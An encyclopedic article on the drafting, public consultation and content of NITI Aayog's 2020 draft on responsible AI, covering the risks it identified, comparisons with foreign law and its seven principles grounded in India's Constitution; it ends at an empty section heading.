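# NITI Aayog's July 2020 Draft "Towards Responsible AI for All" and Its Public Consultation

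## How the draft was prepared and opened to comment

"Towards Responsible AI for All" is a draft policy paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released it in July 2020 and asked the public for comments. The paper, a set of slides, covers the risks of AI systems, proposes seven principles for using them responsibly and sketches how institutions might enforce those principles. In November 2020 NITI Aayog released a second draft, which dealt only with enforcement. It issued revised versions of both drafts in February and August 2021 as a two-part "Approach Document for India".

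### NITI Aayog and the 2018 strategy

India's Union Cabinet set up NITI Aayog by a resolution of 1 January 2015. According to NITI Aayog's *Objectives and Features*, it writes long-term strategies and programmes and advises the central government, the states and the union territories. It cannot make binding rules, so its AI proposals take effect only if Parliament, a ministry or a regulator acts on them.

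NITI Aayog began working on AI in February 2018, when the Committee of Secretaries, a group of the most senior civil servants, asked it to write a national plan in consultation with ministries, academics and companies. NITI Aayog published the result online as a discussion paper on 4 June 2018 (SCC Online, *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*, 2018). The paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), selected five sectors (healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport) and had a chapter on ethics, privacy and security.

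The strategy, whose theme was "AI for All", made recommendations on research, skills, adoption, and guidelines for "responsible AI". According to NITI Aayog's later *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), the strategy called for clear mechanisms to ensure that people use AI responsibly. The reasoning was largely practical. People would not adopt AI on a large scale unless they trusted it, and the safeguards should protect society without stifling research. The July 2020 draft keeps that order of priorities. Its first substantive slide covers the push for rapid adoption, and the next presents ethical concerns as challenges that adoption has met around the world.

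### A slide deck with a disclaimer

The draft had no legal force, and NITI Aayog did not adopt it as its own position. NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) carries a notice on its second slide that the content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog". The notice also calls the information "neither exhaustive nor final" and gives the document's purpose as discussion with stakeholders. Commenters were responding to short bullet points with little supporting argument.

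NITI Aayog put the draft online in July 2020 and posted a copy in November 2020 as "Part 1", to accompany its new draft on enforcement. The two files do not seem to be identical. *Comments on the Working Document* (Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, 2020), one of the published responses, refers to the July file by slide number, and those numbers match the re-posted draft only up to slide 29, where the seven principles appear. The response also discusses a slide on teaching AI ethics at universities (number 33) and slides on "Ethical Committees", panels that would review AI systems inside an institution (numbers 36 to 39). The re-posted draft has no slides devoted to either subject, so some of the 2020 criticism concerns proposals that are not in it. The November draft on enforcement covers both subjects, and NITI Aayog probably moved the slides there from the first draft.

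### Two meetings of invited experts

Most public information about how the draft was prepared comes from a request under India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens ask public bodies for their records. SFLC.in, a Delhi legal organisation that works on digital rights, filed the request on 5 August 2020, asking which experts NITI Aayog had consulted. SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* (2020) summarises the answer.

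NITI Aayog named two meetings, both facilitated by the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The first was the National AI Ethics Framework Consultation Workshop on 13 December 2019, where the speakers included Sanjay S. Sharma of the consulting firm Accenture, IIT Bombay professor Amit Sethi, and Supreme Court lawyer Pavan Duggal. The second was held online on 21 July 2020, with John Havens of the IEEE, an international engineering and standards association, and Gary Marchant, a law professor from Arizona, as speakers. On SFLC.in's reading of the reply, the only civil society organisations that attended were the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which advises on lawmaking. SFLC.in refers here to "the event" in the singular, right after describing the July meeting, so this may not apply to the 2019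 workshop.

The World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* gives the same sequence: the December workshop supplied the basis for the draft, and NITI Aayog presented the draft to AI ethics experts from around the world on 21 July, then released it for public comment. In a note on the slides, NITI Aayog explained that it chose which risks to study based on expert consultations, a review of AI deployments worldwide and interviews with agencies already using AI in India.

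Experts met in December, before there was a draft, and could influence which problems it would take up. The public could only react to slides that already set out risks, principles and enforcement ideas. The first window for public comment lasted less than two weeks, while more than seven months passed between the two expert meetings.

In its comments on the draft, SFLC.in objected that NITI Aayog had relied on experts without publishing a list of them, and said that consultations by the state belong in the public domain. When the reply arrived, SFLC.in added that the draft mentioned only the July meeting and left out the earlier one. The July meeting is the only one the draft names, but the slides also mention "expert consultations" and, in explaining the principles, consultation with a "diverse set of stakeholders", without giving names or dates for either.

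### When the draft came out, and how long people had

SFLC.in gives the draft's release date as 29 July in its appeal for more time, 30 July in its post on the information request and 21 July in its comments. Mohandas and colleagues also give 21 July, as do Tanvi and Prakash in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, written for an Indian AI law society. Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* puts the release in June, which seems unlikely because NITI Aayog prepared the document for a meeting in late July.

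The expert meeting took place on the 21st, and the Forum places the public release after it, so the 29th or 30th is the better date for the release. The 29th has the advantage of coming from a notice that SFLC.in posted within a week of the release.

The sources also differ on the deadline for comments. Tanvi and Prakash give 10 August, with comments to be sent by email to Anna Roy, the NITI Aayog adviser responsible, or through the consultation website civis.vote. SFLC.in gives 10 August in two places, but in its comments it names 31 July as the original deadline. No other source supports that date, which would have given the public two days to respond. The re-posted draft gives 20 August, which could be a misprint or a first, short extension, and nothing else on record settles which. According to SFLC.in, the final deadline was 28 August.

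SFLC.in wrote to Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, asking for the comment deadline to be extended to at least 29 August so that people had a reasonable time to study the draft. It posted news of the letter on 4 August, six days before the first deadline. NITI Aayog later extended the deadline by roughly as much as SFLC.in had asked, but has made no statement linking the extension to the letter.

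### Whether the 30-day rule applied

In its letter, SFLC.in (2020) argued that India's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy requires 30 days of consultation on all legislation and on government policies that ministries and departments release. *A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) also describes the policy as covering draft laws and policies.

The Department of Telecommunications' *Policy on pre-legislative consultation* (2014), which reproduces the Law Ministry's letter of 5 February 2014 and the rules in its appendix, requires consultation only on legislation. Under the letter, every ministry and department must follow the procedure before it submits a legislative proposal to the Cabinet. The procedure also covers subordinate legislation, meaning the rules that the government makes under an Act. The appendix requires the department to publish the draft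 law, or at least its justification, main elements, cost and likely impact, for a minimum of thirty days. The letter mentions policies only in an opening remark that consultation helps to resolve contentious ones.

The thirty-day requirement did not bind NITI Aayog, because a think tank's discussion paper is neither a Bill nor a set of rules. Even where the policy applies, it has little force. *The need and means for Pre-Legislative Consultation in India*, a scholarly article on lawmaking between 2014 and 2023, describes it as non-binding and often overlooked. SFLC.in's better argument, which did not depend on the policy, was that a framework likely to feed into later laws deserves proper scrutiny while it can still be changed. As it turned out, 28 August fell thirty days after 29 July.

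### Who responded

There is a public record of four organisations commenting on the July draft.

- The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, posted its response on 14 August. Mohandas and colleagues welcomed the grounding in the Constitution and asked, among much else, for a definition of AI and for ways to hold private contractors to account.
- SFLC.in criticised the consultation process and the lack of any plan for legislation or for remedies when an AI system harms someone.
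- The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi sent comments on the challenges of designing a regulatory framework. Kakkar and Singh, in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, date them to September 2020 and reuse them in a response to a different government paper on AI.
- NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, submitted feedback after hearing from members and experts. The notice that mentions it, NASSCOM's *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), does not give the content.

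The true number is surely higher, since comments sent by email are public only if the sender publishes them. BSA (2021), a lobby group for global software companies, and the Internet Freedom Foundation (*Going beyond hashtags*), a digital rights group, are sometimes mentioned in this context, but they wrote about the November draft on enforcement, which had its own later consultation. Tanvi and Prakash urged their readers to send opinions, but their article is a summary, not a submission.

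### Whom NITI Aayog thanked

None of the four respondents appears in the acknowledgements of the February 2021 document. The names there come largely from the expert side, including Vidhi and three of the five speakers SFLC.in lists (Sethi, Havens and Marchant). Sharma, Duggal and ORF do not appear.

NITI Aayog named the Forum's Centre as "Knowledge partner" and thanked two of its staff, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Arunima Sarkar. It credited Microsoft with enabling the legal input and listed Google among the expert contributors. The other contributors were mostly researchers: Balaraman Ravindran, Mayank Vatsa, a team from the Public Health Foundation of India, and P. Anandan and Rahul Panicker of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to CeRAI's *Responsible AI Policy*, Ravindran's team at IIT Madras worked on both 2021 documents. Several government bodies gave input,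 including the electronics ministry, the central bank and the National Health Authority. NASSCOM's absence is a little surprising, because NITI Aayog had thanked it in the 2018 strategy.

In the August 2021 *Approach Document for India*, Satish and Syal (2021) name mostly the same people. They credit the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas with the legal input this time, and identify Rohini Srivathsa, one of the experts from the February list, as a Microsoft employee. Some of these people also saw the enforcement proposals before the public did. NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) thanks Vatsa, Havens, two members of Vidhi and a team from Google for reviewing it.

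The lists are weak evidence of whether commenters influenced the text, because acknowledgements usually go to collaborators and a commenter can change a text without being mentioned. In the foreword to the February document, Rajiv Kumar, NITI Aayog's vice chairman, listed "wider public consultations" among the paper's sources, alongside talks with ministries and experts over the previous 15 months. But he did not say who had taken part, what they had asked for or what NITI Aayog had accepted.

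NITI Aayog does not appear to have published the comments, a summary of them or a response. None of these is in its *Information Disclosed on own Initiative* (2025), which lists documents that its IT and telecom division makes available without a formal request. The list has four entries on AI: the 2018 strategy, the two approach documents and a later paper on facial recognition. Such a short list cannot prove that no other documents exist, and someone could still request the comments under the Right to Information Act. The 2014 policy would have required a summary of the feedback on the department's website if the draft had been a Bill, but no such obligation applied to a think tank's slides. Without the comments, the only way to trace their influence is to compare the wording of the drafts with that of the 2021 documents.

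### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2018 | NITI Aayog places the national AI strategy online |
| 13 December 2019 | First expert workshop |
| 21 July 2020 | Second expert meeting, held online, discusses the draft |
| 29 or 30 July 2020 | Probable date of the public release |
| 4–5 August 2020 | SFLC.in announces its letter asking for more time, then files its information request |
| 10 August 2020 | First deadline, by most accounts |
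| 28 August 2020 | Extended deadline, according to SFLC.in |
| 11 September 2020 | SFLC.in posts NITI Aayog's reply on the expert meetings |
| November 2020 | Second draft, on enforcement, opens for comment; first draft goes online again as "Part 1" |
| 15 January 2021 | Final deadline for comments on the second draft |
| February 2021 | Approach Document, Part 1: the principles |
| August 2021 | Approach Document, Part 2: putting the principles into practice |

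## The risks the draft identified and the laws it examined

The draft lists seven direct risks of AI, which it calls "systems considerations", and two indirect ones, which it calls "societal considerations". A "direct impact" falls on citizens who are subject to a specific AI system, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. An "indirect impact" comes from the spread of AI through society, as when automation eliminates jobs.

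### Narrow AI and the missing definition

The draft covers only "Artificial Narrow Intelligence" and does not explain the term. In the February 2021 document, NITI Aayog defined narrow AI as systems designed for specific problems that would ordinarily require an expert. It did not cover artificial general intelligence, which would have abilities as broad as a person's, or superintelligence, which would surpass people.

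Partly because of this limit, the draft lists fewer risks than later official documents do. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary of the framework the government released in November 2025, includes loss of control over AI systems and the misuse of generative AI. The 2020 draft has no slide on either, though it briefly mentions deepfakes as an example of indirect impact.

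Mohandas and colleagues, commenting for the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), wanted a definition of AI itself so that any rules would fit the technology. They offered one from their own research, a "dynamic learning system" that people can use in making decisions and acting on them. The February 2021 document does define AI, but NITI Aayog based that definition on the 2018 strategy, describing AI as a group of technologies that enable machines to emulate the human abilities to sense, comprehend and act. It mentions learning only as something that augments these abilities, so it is unclear whether it covers software that follows fixed rules, which the CIS definition would exclude.

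### Opaque systems

Two of the systems considerations deal with opacity. A machine-learning model learns its own way of relating inputs to correct answers, and nobody can fully trace how complex models do this. Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. If the training and test data share an accidental pattern, the model can score well on the test and then fail in use. The February 2021 document cites a 2016 experiment in which an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the picture's background.

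Kakkar and Singh saw a related problem with systems that cross borders. The draft repeats the 2018 strategy's ambition of making India the "AI Garage" for 40% of the world, building systems there for use elsewhere. India would also import systems from the US, the EU and China. In both cases, people would use AI in a setting it was not designed for, and Kakkar and Singh wanted regulatory standards for checking that it was safe there.

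The other consideration about opacity is whether people can find out why a system made a particular decision. NITI Aayog said that simple linear models are easier to interpret, but deep learning is usually more accurate. Without explanations, auditors struggle to check compliance, developers struggle to find errors, and users may not trust the system. The draft's example is cancer diagnosis. The 2021 document says that doctors using IBM's Watson for Oncology learned nothing new when its results matched their own and assumed it was wrong when the results differed, and that many hospitals stopped using it.

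The question on the draft's slide is whether "users of the AI system" can understand a decision. Mohandas and colleagues objected that the user is often not the person affected. Police officers use facial recognition, for example, but it affects the people and communities they police. In February 2021 NITI Aayog replaced "users" with "relevant stakeholders" and explained that these include auditors, regulators and "people affected by the decisions".

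The new wording is close to what CIS had requested, but CIS's comment may not have caused the change. Any of the experts NITI Aayog was also consulting could have made the same point, and by November 2020 NITI Aayog was already proposing separate training for a system's "user" and for the "impacted stakeholder". The term "relevant stakeholders" also puts officials who run a system in the same group as the people it assesses, which misses CIS's related concern that the officials may have power over those people.

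### Bias

AI systems can treat similar people differently. NITI Aayog attributed this to the systems' designers and the real-world examples they use for training, and noted that large-scale use multiplies the effect. Its example is a tool Amazon tried for rating job applicants. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it rated men above women. In 2021 NITI Aayog added an American system for allocating healthcare that discriminated against black patients, and a passport photo checker that worked badly for people of Asian descent. The draft and the 2021 document both name caste among the possible grounds of bias, but neither gives an Indian case.

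Mohandas and colleagues found the division between direct and indirect impact unclear, because the overall deployment of AI can also have tangible effects on people's lives. They preferred to distinguish direct discrimination, where someone deliberately uses the technology to discriminate, from disparate impact, where the discriminatory effect is unintended. NITI Aayog kept its own division in 2021 but lengthened the definitions. The CIS distinction would not have worked for the whole list of risks, since a security flaw or a lost job need not involve discrimination. But it would have improved the slide on bias, because nobody at Amazon seems to have set out to reject women, and a rule that banned only deliberate discrimination would not cover that case.

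### How accuracy can hide exclusion

When a government uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, an error can deny someone a service the state guarantees. NITI Aayog warned that a system can be highly accurate and still do badly on other measures.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a benefit and 950,000 of them are entitled to it. The system wrongly refuses 2% of the entitled applicants and catches 45,000 of the 50,000 who are not.

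| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 931,000 | 19,000 | 950,000 |
| Not entitled | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The system decides 976,000 cases correctly, so it is 97.6% accurate. Yet it refuses 19,000 people a benefit they are owed, and they make up almost 30% of everyone refused. Approving every applicant would be 95% accurate and would exclude nobody entitled to the benefit. Accuracy gives the same weight to paying someone who does not qualify as to refusing someone who does, although the second mistake may be much worse for the person affected.

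The February 2021 document describes how India's National Health Authority planned for this kind of mistake. The Authority runs Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana, a public health insurance scheme that pays hospitals directly for treating patients, and uses AI to flag claims that may be fraudulent. According to NITI Aayog, a flag never stops treatment. The state's anti-fraud unit receives the reasons for the flag and investigates, and the hospital is paid only after the queries are resolved.

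The agency also addressed this concern in its tender. It reserved 8% of the bid evaluation for how well a system could use feedback to reduce false positives and handle errors, and it tied part of the vendor's payment to the ratio of true positives to total cases. It also set a minimum number and value of detected frauds so that vendors could not meet these terms by flagging very few cases.

Because treatment and payment are separate steps, a false alarm under this arrangement delays the hospital's payment rather than the patient's treatment. With a pension, the payment is the benefit, so delaying it would harm the applicant. Hospitals that often wait for payment might also become reluctant to treat patients under the scheme, a risk the document does not discuss. For consequential decisions, NITI Aayog described human intervention as the typical safeguard and wanted people to have a way to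 object, especially to decisions about critical government services. It also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to depend too much on automated systems.

### Accountability, privacy and security

Many people and organisations contribute to an AI system, and some systems keep learning after deployment. This makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a particular harm. As a result, according to NITI Aayog, injured people have difficulty obtaining a remedy and developers have less reason to be careful.

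One news headline at the start of the draft is about an investor who sued after automated trades lost him $20 million. According to the 2021 document, Li Kin-kan, who is based in Hong Kong, had let an AI system manage $250 million of his own money plus borrowed funds. An Austrian company had developed the system and a London firm managed it. NITI Aayog also described the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely checked on their drivers.

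On privacy, the draft's main example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which used the data of 1.6 million patients without their prior consent. The draft also warns that a model's outputs can reveal sensitive information. Researchers have recovered patients' genetic data this way. In 2021 NITI Aayog replaced the DeepMind case with Clearview AI, an American company that trained facial recognition on over 3 billion images from social media and provided it to police forces.

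The last systems consideration is security. Attackers can tamper with training data, steal a model or design inputs that cause errors. The 2021 document shows a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers added a little visual noise.

### Jobs and propaganda

The slide on jobs cites a forecast that machines could take over many of the tasks Indian workers perform, and singles out manufacturing and IT services. NITI Aayog was fairly optimistic, because earlier technologies had raised productivity and changed jobs. It recommended tracking job profiles in the short term, along with training and changes to the law.

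Mohandas and colleagues wanted the analysis to consider inequality. They wrote that few women work in India's formal economy and that women face a proportionally greater risk of losing their jobs to automation. They asked for training programmes that reach such groups and take caste, income and geography into account. The 2021 text has a longer list of next steps, including more rigorous study of automation, incentives for lifelong learning and protection for people in new kinds of work "such as gig workers". The list does not mention women. The reference to gig workers must have come from somewhere other than the CIS comments, which do not mention them.

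The second societal consideration is the use of psychological profiling to spread propaganda. The draft cites Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target political messages, and the hate speech that led to ethnic violence in Myanmar. It adds that automatic detection of hate speech works less well in local languages and calls for research on this. In 2021 NITI Aayog expanded the Cambridge Analytica case, noting that it affected up to 87 million users, 562,455 of them in India. But it dropped the Myanmar example and the call for research on local languages, which seems a loss for a country with as many languages as India.

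### Beneficial uses and accessibility

SFLC.in complained that the draft covered only the negative effects of AI. It asked for examples of AI improving government services, helping disabled and elderly people and children with special needs, analysing climate data and controlling disease. The complaint was slightly unfair, since the draft opens with AI's economic potential and names a few companies, but the draft has no case studies of benefits.

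The 2021 document describes four Indian projects:

- 1,100 cameras that raised an alert when crowds at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a religious festival, became too dense
- a smartphone tool for identifying babies with low birth weight
- a device for detecting early breast cancer, from the startup NIRAMAI, which the draft had already named
- a plan to predict which expectant mothers might drop out of health programmes

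None of them concerns disability, old age, climate or the spread of disease. NITI Aayog presented the festival cameras purely as a benefit and took its main example of surveillance from the United States.

Mohandas and colleagues had also raised accessibility, suggesting voice interfaces, multilingual support and easier access to government aid. The 2021 text mentions "regional language chatbots or voice interfaces" for welfare services only in a parenthesis, and it does not mention disabled users.

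The same CIS comments criticised the "AI Garage" idea on the grounds that, without regulation, Indians could become guinea pigs for untested technology. The 2021 document does not use the phrase "AI Garage", but the idea remains in a passage about research that would solve social problems and "serve as the test bed of AI innovations" before India scales them globally.

### What existing law covered

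NITI Aayog concluded that legal protection against AI-related harms "largely exists, but needs to adapt". It reasoned that many of the harms are not new, so existing laws already cover most of the systems considerations. The Consumer Protection Act, for instance, provides for accountability, but India would still need a framework for assigning accountability when AI is involved. Some sectors might need laws of their own. If the state used AI in administrative decisions, it would have to explain how it reached them.

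The draft compares three other jurisdictions with India.

| | AI-specific guidance | Sector rules | General laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework (voluntary) | Principles for AI in finance (voluntary) | Personal Data Protection Act |
| EU | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (voluntary) | Oversight of "high-risk" uses in a few sectors | General Data Protection Regulation |
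| US | Ten principles for federal agencies | Credit, health and financial privacy laws | Californian privacy act; a proposed bill on algorithms |
| India | "Not yet defined" | Medical device rules; a circular from the securities regulator | IT Act and its data rules, Consumer Protection Act, Right to Information Act; a draft data protection Bill |

The entries come under the heading "What exists today?", although some of the measures were not yet in place. The American bill was only a proposal, as the draft notes, and Kakkar and Singh described the EU's stricter treatment of high-risk AI as still under consideration. The 2021 text is worded more carefully, describing an oversight mechanism as something the EU suggested. But it omits the American credit laws, which according to the draft contain provisions for explaining adverse decisions.

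According to the draft, India lacks overarching principles and needs to adapt its rules on privacy, inclusiveness and accountability. Tanvi and Prakash took this to mean that the country needed AI-specific laws, which goes further than the draft. Privacy was the weakest point, because much of the protection NITI Aayog had in mind depended on a Bill that Parliament had still not passed in February 2021. India did not get a data protection act until 2023.

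Mohandas and colleagues thought explaining state decisions was not enough. They wanted a person or public body to make the final decision wherever officials have power over those affected, and suggested a moratorium on uses with high potential for harm and unpredictable effects, including in policing and the courts. The 2021 document recommends human involvement and a right to contest decisions when the potential harm is high, but not a moratorium.

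SFLC.in had asked for a legislative roadmap, but NITI Aayog did not provide one. In 2021, NITI Aayog argued that regulation has historically lagged behind technology and that countries generally reserve binding rules for matters they understand well. It proposed a "graded risk-based approach", in which the degree of control would depend on the use and its risks, but set no timetable for any law.

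The graded approach came from more than the public comments. Among the commenters, Kakkar and Singh favoured stricter rules for higher-risk uses, particularly government ones such as benefits and policing. But the World Economic Forum reported in August 2020 that experts consulted on the draft already preferred to sort AI uses by risk, and NITI Aayog called for a "flexible risk-based approach" in its November 2020 draft.

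The government relied on existing law for several more years. In December 2025 it told Parliament that a general AI law was "not required at this stage", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). India's first binding rules specific to AI took effect on 20 February 2026. They apply only to online intermediaries and cover deepfakes and other realistic synthetic content, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*.

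By July 2026 the position had changed. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's most senior official, said existing provisions had been adequate so far but separate legislation was probably now needed. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that in October the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month.

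## The seven principles and their basis in the Constitution

The July 2020 draft proposes seven principles for responsible AI:

1. Safety and reliability
2. Equality
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. Privacy and security
5. Transparency
6. Accountability
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The draft names the seven principles but does not explain them, as Tanvi and Prakash noted while the consultation was open. NITI Aayog first defined them in the February 2021 document, so people who commented in 2020 had only the names to respond to. NITI Aayog kept the names and their order but changed the underlying idea the principles were meant to serve.

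### The case for common principles

NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), the re-posted draft, argues in two slides that a common set of principles would help ensure that the many groups that shape AI all use it beneficially. Ministries write policies and buy systems, regulators supervise their own sectors, and other bodies set technical standards, while citizens live with the results.

NITI Aayog did not say what would go wrong without a common set of principles. Kakkar and Singh, commenting for the Centre for Communication Governance, argued that sector regulators were already writing their own rules on AI and that divergent rules would create uncertainty. They also doubted that every regulator had the technical expertise to work alone.

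The second slide gives three sources for the principles. Cases of harm around the world showed which problems mattered for India, and the Constitution supplied the values. The third source was international standards from bodies such as UNESCO and the IEEE, which India's principles had to be compatible with if it wanted to collaborate with other countries.

NITI Aayog wrote that the Supreme Court has defined India's prevailing morality as "constitutional morality", and that the principles therefore flow from the Constitution and the laws made under it. This explains why Indian principles should respect constitutional rights, but not why NITI Aayog chose these seven. The list probably draws more on international models. Kakkar and Singh counted equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination among the most common AI principles worldwide, and NITI Aayog acknowledged in 2021 that it had drawn on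 similar initiatives abroad.

The World Economic Forum described the principles as "long lasting" and applicable to any use of AI, but also said they would need to evolve. A constitutional basis makes it easier for them to both last and evolve, since the values can stay the same while the definitions change.

### Constitutional morality in the courts

Constitutional morality is a doctrine of the Indian courts under which the Constitution's values override prevailing social attitudes. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (February 2021) calls it a basis for protecting minorities against majorities. It names two cases, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar, and attributes both to the Supreme Court, which is wrong for Naz Foundation.

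Both cases concerned Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, a colonial law that criminalised gay sex. In Naz Foundation (2009), the Delhi High Court held that the law could not apply to consenting adults in private. The government had defended the law partly on grounds of public morality. The court answered that popular disapproval cannot justify restricting fundamental rights, and that only constitutional morality might do so. The Supreme Court reversed this judgment in 2013. In 2018, in Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India, it overruled that decision and decriminalised consensual sex between adults of the same sex.

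The Supreme Court's ruling in the Naz Foundation litigation was therefore the opposite of the one NITI Aayog had in mind. The mistake appears twice in the 2021 document, once in the introduction signed by Amitabh Kant and once in the chapter on principles. The 2020 slide names no cases, so the error must have entered during the rewriting. It barely weakens the argument, because Navtej Johar alone is enough to support the point.

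The doctrine is useful in AI policy, although NITI Aayog did not explain how. Kakkar and Singh warned that cleaning biased datasets would not be enough, because the data come from a "biased, unequal and discriminatory world". If constitutional values override social attitudes, a developer cannot defend a biased model by showing that it reflects society accurately.

The doctrine was less settled than NITI Aayog's wording implies. In 2018 the Supreme Court overturned a custom that excluded women of menstruating age from the Sabarimala temple in Kerala. When it considered petitions to review that ruling in 2019, it referred seven wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Review* lists the meaning of "morality" in Articles 25 and 26, which protect religious freedom, among the key issues. Nine judges upheld the referral in February 2020, five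 months before the draft came out.

The government has since argued against constitutional morality, the doctrine NITI Aayog had relied on. Bakshi's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026) reports that Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the nine judges in April that the doctrine could not be used to judge claims under Article 25. LawStreet Journal reports that he also criticised its use in Navtej Johar. The judges reserved their decision on 14 May 2026, and one of them hinted in November that it would come by 18 December, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*. A ruling against the doctrine would weaken NITI Aayog's stated reasoning, but the constitutional articles on equality and liberty would still apply.

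### The constitutional provisions

The 2020 slides mention constitutional rights without citing any article. In 2021 NITI Aayog added a list of constitutional provisions but connected them to the risks in general rather than to individual principles, so the last column here pairs provisions with principles by subject.

| Provision | NITI Aayog's summary | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Equal treatment of people who are equally placed | Equality |
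| Articles 15 and 16 | No discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste or sex; affirmative action allowed | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| Article 21 | Right to life, including healthcare | Safety and reliability |
| Article 21 | Right to privacy | Privacy and security |
| Article 38 | Economic welfare and less inequality | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| No article given | Transparent decisions; accountability of the state | Transparency; accountability |

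NITI Aayog introduced all of these as fundamental rights, but Article 38 is a directive principle, a goal for the state that courts cannot enforce. The summary also places the duty to secure a living wage under Article 38, but it is in Article 43. Freedom of speech, in Article 19, is missing, although Kakkar and Singh had named it, along with freedom of assembly and association, among the rights that AI threatens.

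A larger difficulty is that fundamental rights mainly bind the state. Article 16, for instance, covers public employment, so it would not have applied to Amazon's hiring tool, the draft's main example of bias, even if Amazon had used it in India. NITI Aayog wanted its principles to guide companies as well, so for private employers the non-discrimination principle goes further than the constitutional article it is based on. Mohandas and colleagues addressed part of this problem, arguing that when a private company performs a public function for the state, citizens should be able to hold the state accountable for violations of their rights.

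### Safety and reliability

Under the 2021 definition, AI should work reliably as intended, with safeguards for everyone it affects. NITI Aayog called for monitoring throughout a system's life, and for ways to complain and be compensated if the system causes unexpected harm.

Kakkar and Singh distinguished reliability from safety, the two halves of this principle. A reliable system does what its designers intended, while a safe one does its job without harming people or the environment. A system can be reliable but unsafe if its designers intended the wrong thing. They mainly proposed that human oversight vary with the risk. For example, a person would review every decision on government benefits before it took effect, and a person could take control of an autonomous vehicle in real time. In less sensitive cases, human review after a complaint might be enough. For particularly sensitive sectors,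 they suggested registration with a central authority, as India requires for medical devices.

These proposals come from Kakkar and Singh's later telecom paper, so some may be additions to what they sent NITI Aayog.

### Equality and non-discrimination

The principle of equality requires AI systems to treat people alike when their circumstances relevant to the decision are the same. The principle of inclusivity and non-discrimination also says that AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, deepen historic divisions such as caste, or unfairly exclude people from services. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to challenge it.

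The definition lists religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth and residence. It omits sexual orientation, which is odd because both cases NITI Aayog cited concerned gay people. The broader word "identity" would presumably cover sexual orientation.

Kakkar and Singh had a more ambitious idea of equality that included wide access to technology and using AI to reduce differences in power and wealth. They were also more technical about discrimination, describing six ways it can enter a system. One is the choice of what to measure. If an employer in a city centre counts punctuality as a sign of a good employee, the system may learn to reject people from distant, poorer suburbs. Another is the use of proxies, where the developer removes a sensitive characteristic but the system uses other data that correspond to it. Kakkar and Singh proposed a checklist for direct bias, indirect bias,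 equity and diversity. The developer, an outside auditor or a regulator would apply it, depending on the risk.

Mohandas and colleagues asked that affected groups take part in designing systems and that complaint procedures require no digital skills. In its 2021 definition, NITI Aayog says that complaint procedures must be accessible to everyone "irrespective of their background", which partly meets the second request.

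### Affirmative action and a model that ignores caste

Article 15 allows the state to make special provision for disadvantaged groups, including reserved places in education. NITI Aayog mentioned this provision in its summary of the Constitution but left it out of the principles.

A public college has 100 places and reserves 15 for applicants from the Scheduled Castes, which Indian society long treated as untouchable. A model ranks all the applicants by their predicted results, without data on their caste. If the college ignored the reservation and admitted the top 100, it would take 6 Scheduled Caste applicants.

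With the reservation, the top 85 applicants receive the open places, and 4 of them are from the Scheduled Castes. The next 15 Scheduled Caste applicants on the list receive the reserved places. The college now admits 19 Scheduled Caste applicants, and 13 other applicants who ranked in the top 100 are not admitted.

The principle of equality allows this if caste is "relevant" to admission, because the college is then treating different cases differently. If only predicted results are relevant, the college is violating the principle by treating like cases differently. NITI Aayog did not say who decides what is relevant. Kakkar and Singh's reading of the constitutional right to equality could resolve this, since it requires special treatment for people in different situations.

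The principle of non-discrimination is harder to satisfy. Read literally, it protects the 13 qualified applicants who lost their places because of their caste. But under the same principle, AI should not deepen historic divisions, which favours the reservation. A short exception for lawful affirmative action would have removed the conflict.

Hiding caste from the model does not guarantee fairness either, because a surname, village or school can act as a proxy. An auditor needs to know the applicants' caste to find out whether this is happening. Developers following the self-assessment guide in the 2021 document also need such data to calculate error rates for different population groups. The college could keep caste out of the ranking, apply the reservation as a separate public rule and give the caste data only to auditors.

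### Privacy, transparency and accountability

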